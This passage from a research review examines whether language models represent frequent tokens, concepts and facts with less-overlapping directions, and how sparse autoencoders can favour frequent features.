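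The classifiers in these experiments also had many more dimensions than classes, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why their common and rare classes differ. Fang and colleagues note that popular networks usually have tens or hundreds of times as many dimensions as classes. A ResNet-18, for example, has 512 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens.

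For squared error, Dang and colleagues also solved the case with fewer dimensions than classes. If no two classes are the same size, the network keeps at most the $m$ largest and drops the rest, like the linear network that stores only its $m$ most important features. Under cross-entropy, the network doesn't have to drop any classes. Even in two dimensions, if we space any number of classifier vectors evenly around a circle and give each class a mean in the direction of its own vector, the correct class will always have the highest score. Dang and colleagues (2024) left open which arrangement is best for unequal classes under cross-entropy when there are too few dimensions. If rare tokens turn out to have crowded classifier vectors in a language model, a shortage of dimensions could be the cause, but regularisation can produce a similar pattern even when there are enough dimensions.

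## Is the ordering visible in language models?

Language models should be a good place to look for an importance ordering. They have many more tokens than dimensions, and some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. But nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers have to choose a substitute. The simplest is the vocabulary, because every token has its own vector and we can count how often it occurs.

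A token can have two vectors. Its *input embedding* is the vector the model starts from when it reads the token. Its *output embedding* is the classifier vector described in the previous section. Some models use the same vectors for both, which is called weight tying.

### Average overlap between tokens

Liu and colleagues measured the output embeddings of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. Every token had a nonzero vector, and the vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so the researchers concluded that these models are in strong superposition. The mean squared cosine similarity across all pairs of vectors fell roughly as $1/m$ as the model width $m$ increased, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line.

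Random vectors would give about the same average. For GPT-2 small, their mean squared overlap is 0.00130, and the lowest possible value is 0.00128.

The average also doesn't show whether frequent tokens overlap less than rare ones. Liu and colleagues found that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. With that distribution, the 1,000 most frequent tokens out of 50,000 make up about two thirds of all text, but only 4% of token pairs include at least one of them. If those pairs had half the usual squared overlap, the overall average would fall by only 2%, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

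A component shared by all the output embeddings can also change the mean squared overlap without affecting the model's predictions. If it made up 5% of each vector's squared length, it would add 0.0025 to the mean, almost twice the random value for GPT-2 small. Liu and colleagues don't describe removing such a component.

They also fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0 ,$$

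where $C$ is the same for all models and $L_0$ depends on the model family and the dataset. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of about 1 in their strongly superposed toy networks. This supports their theory that overlap limits the loss, but it doesn't test for an importance ordering, because the toy networks had exponents near 1 even when all features were equally frequent. Wider language models are usually deeper as well, and Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate.

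The toy results suggest that any ordering among GPT-2 small's tokens would probably be gradual, without a distinct group of badly crowded rare tokens. The limit of roughly $m^2/2$ well-separated features is about 295,000 for this model, almost six times the size of its vocabulary, so all its tokens could belong to the well-separated group.

### Are frequent tokens better separated?

A limited search found no studies that break these overlaps down by token frequency. The closest results, from other measurements of word vectors, conflict with each other.

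In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They compared its activations for the same word in different sentences and for different words. For frequent words, cosine similarity was lower than human judgements of similarity would suggest, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. They conjecture that frequent and rare words have different geometry in the model. This could mean that frequent words have more room. But the activation for a word also depends on the words around it, so frequent words may be more spread out because they appear in more varied contexts.

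Older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, suggest the opposite. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. Frequent words would then overlap with each other, even though those overlaps should add the most to a reconstruction loss.

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced each token with the one whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. Replacing a rare word moved the embedding further than replacing a common one, which suggests that common words have closer neighbours. However, the paper measured distance, which depends on length as well as angle. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart are separated by a distance of 1 if both have length 1, but only 0.5 if both have length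 0.5.

Some of the overlap between tokens also reflects how the model uses them. *Probability Signature* (2025) describes a group of tokens, including "/a", "/b" and "/c", that had very similar embeddings. The same few symbols usually followed all of them in the training data. The token "/e", from the same family, never occurred in the data, and its embedding was not similar to the others. If training rarely moves a token's vector from its random starting point, the vector can look well separated because the model has learned little about the token. This could hide or even reverse an importance ordering in a plot of overlap against frequency.

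### Are frequent tokens' vectors longer or shorter?

The findings on length conflict too, partly because they come from different matrices and different stages of training. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) examined two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, after 10,000 training steps. One had separate input and output embeddings, and the other used one shared (tied) matrix for both.

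The separate input embeddings had barely moved from their starting values, and most had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. The output embeddings had changed much more. Their length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens. The tied embeddings followed the same pattern. Whether more frequent tokens have longer vectors therefore depends on the range of frequencies compared.

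Tied embeddings resemble output embeddings because most of their early training signal comes from the output layer. Lopardo and colleagues found that this layer supplied about 70% of the gradient in the first 1,000 steps. When they multiplied a tied model's input gradients by five during training, the cosine similarity between its embeddings and an untied model's output embeddings, measured after alignment, fell from 0.384 to 0.369. The change is small and comes from one training run per setting, but it is consistent with their explanation. Measurements of a tied model such as GPT-2 therefore probably reflect how it predicts tokens more than how it processes them as input.

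Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite earlier studies in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors. They also measured how far each token's input embedding moved around its average position later in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models they tested, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. In two multilingual EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. A short vector moves less than a long one when both turn through the same angle, so the result doesn't show that frequent tokens have steadier directions. Even a steady direction could overlap with many others.

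Output embeddings also have to account for how common each token is. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies dimensions of the last layer that have extreme values on most inputs. The eight models tested had 4 to 38 of these outlier dimensions, out of several thousand. Setting all 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B to zero lowered its next-token accuracy on 50,000 passages from 43.0% to 34.3%, and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero made almost no difference. With only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

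In many of these dimensions, the output embedding values correlated with token frequency, so the dimensions tend to raise the scores of common tokens together. Five of the eight models showed this clearly, while OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B differed in various ways.

This makes overlaps between frequent tokens hard to interpret. Suppose the vectors of two frequent tokens share a component because both tokens are common, and that component accounts for 10% of each vector's squared length. It alone gives them a cosine similarity of 0.1, about seven times the typical overlap of random vectors in 5,120 dimensions, the width of Pythia-12B. The tokens could look crowded even if the rest of their vectors, which the model uses to tell them apart, were well separated. A fair comparison would have to remove the shared component first.

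### Adding training data about one concept

Changing how often a concept appears in the training data gives stronger evidence than comparing tokens in a finished model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* comes closest to such an experiment. It varied how much toxic text a model saw during pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text.

The researchers started with a toy transformer with four layers and four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three Markov chains, which are rules that choose each symbol based on the one before it. Each chain used the same four symbols and could produce four distinct sequences. The researchers counted each sequence as a feature, giving twelve features in four dimensions. They made one chain rarer than the others, then increased its share of the data in stages. At each stage, they trained ten networks with different random seeds.

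The researchers estimated each feature's direction with linear probes and measured its *entanglement*, the largest overlap it had with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |\hat W_i \cdot \hat W_j| .$$

When the chain supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As the chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply toward the others' average of about 0.8.

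This is evidence that frequency affects directions, because the researchers changed the frequency themselves. But the features didn't become very clean. Extra data reduced the rare features' entanglement only to roughly the level we would expect by chance, which is an average of about 0.84 for twelve random directions in four dimensions. The Welch bound for this case is 0.43. The experiment also took a feature that was rarer than the others and brought its frequency closer to theirs, so it doesn't show whether making a feature more common than the others would give it extra room.

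The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of toxic content. The proportion of 4chan data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each proportion.

To measure how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers used 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not toxic. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, and tested the probes on texts held back from training. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points; p = 0.0002). The model with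 4chan data also had more heads with very accurate probes. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens whose output embeddings were closest to each model's toxicity direction. About six were toxic in the model without 4chan data, and about 11 in the model with it.

These results measure how well a probe detects toxicity, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. A probe might become more accurate because the directions overlap less, because the toxicity vector is longer, or because the model has learned to recognise more kinds of toxic text. The model with the most 4chan data also trained on over a quarter more text in total. Training another model with the same amount of extra text from a harmless forum would help rule out the amount of text as the explanation. The heads within a network aren't independent samples, so the p-value probably overstates how certain the result is.

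Without any intervention, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text. When the researchers shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation, toxicity first fell and then rose as the proportion of 4chan data increased. A less entangled direction could explain the initial fall, but so could a more accurate estimate of the direction, since the researchers chose the heads whose probes were most accurate.

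### Facts that appear more often

Frequency also predicts how well a linear map can describe a model's factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they estimated a linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("France") to its activation for the answer ("Paris"). They scored each map by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to another answer from the same relation.

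The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. In OLMo-7B, scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. A rare relation could score poorly even when the model knew the facts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given some examples, but the linear map scored only 44% on this relation, whose pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average.

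The researchers checked OLMo at eight points during training and found that the same count thresholds applied early and late. The number of times the model has seen a relation grows during training, while the relation's frequency stays roughly the same. A rare relation below the threshold may therefore need only more training, like the rare features that a wide network eventually learns. The correlation could reflect this temporary ordering rather than a lasting shortage of dimensions, and the score doesn't measure overlap.

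Merullo and colleagues raise another possibility, that common concepts may only be easier to identify with current methods.

### Do sparse autoencoders find frequent features more easily?

This possibility matters even more for sparse autoencoders, because they have to discover features without a list of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j ,$$

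where $b$ is an offset and only a few of the coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero on any input. Each $d_j$ is an estimated feature direction, and researchers call the direction together with its coefficient a *latent*. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$.

As in the toy networks, missing a frequent feature adds more to this loss than missing a rare one. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to find frequent features more accurately, even if the language model stores all features equally well.

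In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction, chosen without regard to frequency, so any ordering of the true directions by importance was due to chance. Frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and used about the right number on each input.

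All four autoencoder designs tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A researcher who saw only the autoencoders' output might conclude that the network stored frequent features more cleanly, although these data contained no such difference.

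The range of feature frequencies helps explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most features. In this set-up, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. Frequency isn't the only difficulty, because when the researchers made every feature equally frequent, BatchTopK still recovered only three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The autoencoder's design can therefore affect the results more than the geometry it is supposed to reveal does.

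*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%. The directions are initially random, and a short optimisation reduces their overlaps without taking frequency into account. However, more frequent features have slightly larger values when active. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect real language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. At most a quarter of the features can therefore have a latent to themselves.

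The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed activations. The best autoencoder averaged about 0.88. Linear probes they trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages may cover different features, but they suggest the activations contain information the autoencoders fail to extract.

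Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't break these scores down by frequency, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark how large the bias towards frequent features is under realistic conditions. They note, however, that very rare features are hard to learn and that very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error. They also found that one autoencoder design, matching pursuit, explained more variance as they increased the overlap between the true features, even though it identified those features less accurately. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without having found the right directions.

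### Controls with random directions

We can't compare a latent with the true feature in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on activations from such models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, while restricting part of what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, the directions $d_j$ stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active.

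These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, on whether another language model could describe when a latent is active. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a named concept with a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output without affecting others. Finding that latents for frequent features are easier to describe than latents for rare ones would therefore be weak evidence that frequent features have better directions in the model.

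Shi and colleagues point out that this control has limits. Even when the directions stay random, the autoencoder can learn when to use them, so its scores don't come from chance alone. The scores for changing facts were also uninformative in the other layers and models tested, where ordinary and restricted autoencoders both scored about 0.5. Autoencoders with random directions did much worse than ordinary ones on a different task, controlling how GPT-2 small identifies which person a sentence refers to.

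Shi and colleagues also describe a study of a model that had learned chess from written lists of moves. The researchers used the same random-weights control as Borobia and colleagues, and measured how well individual autoencoder latents could identify facts about the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on the random one, so their latents reflected something the model had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders had missed much of the information about the board. A property can therefore look poorly represented in an autoencoder even when it is easy to read from the activations.

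The bias doesn't always favour frequent or prominent features, because an autoencoder may split one feature among several latents. In one case Shi and colleagues discuss, an autoencoder used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, while another, trained to preserve the model's output, used two. If a researcher counted all 593 latents as separate features, their overlaps would make this direction seem very crowded.

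A better test would measure the autoencoder's bias and compare it with the ordering in the language model. Researchers could keep the frequencies and typical values of the latents they found, give them random directions, and train a new autoencoder on artificial activations generated from these features. Any link between frequency and cleanness in its output would come from the method, so only a stronger link in the original model would be evidence of an importance ordering. The artificial features should be correlated as the original ones are, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations slightly reduced F1 scores.

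Researchers could also measure the effect of interference on the loss directly. In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) removed connections between features in a toy network one at a time and recorded how the loss changed. Removing a connection the task needs raises the loss, while removing one that exists only because features overlap leaves it unchanged or lowers it. Doing this for every pair in a large model is impractical, since ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. But Olah and colleagues think it should be feasible for a small number of connections, which would be enough to compare a sample of frequent features with a sample of rare ones.
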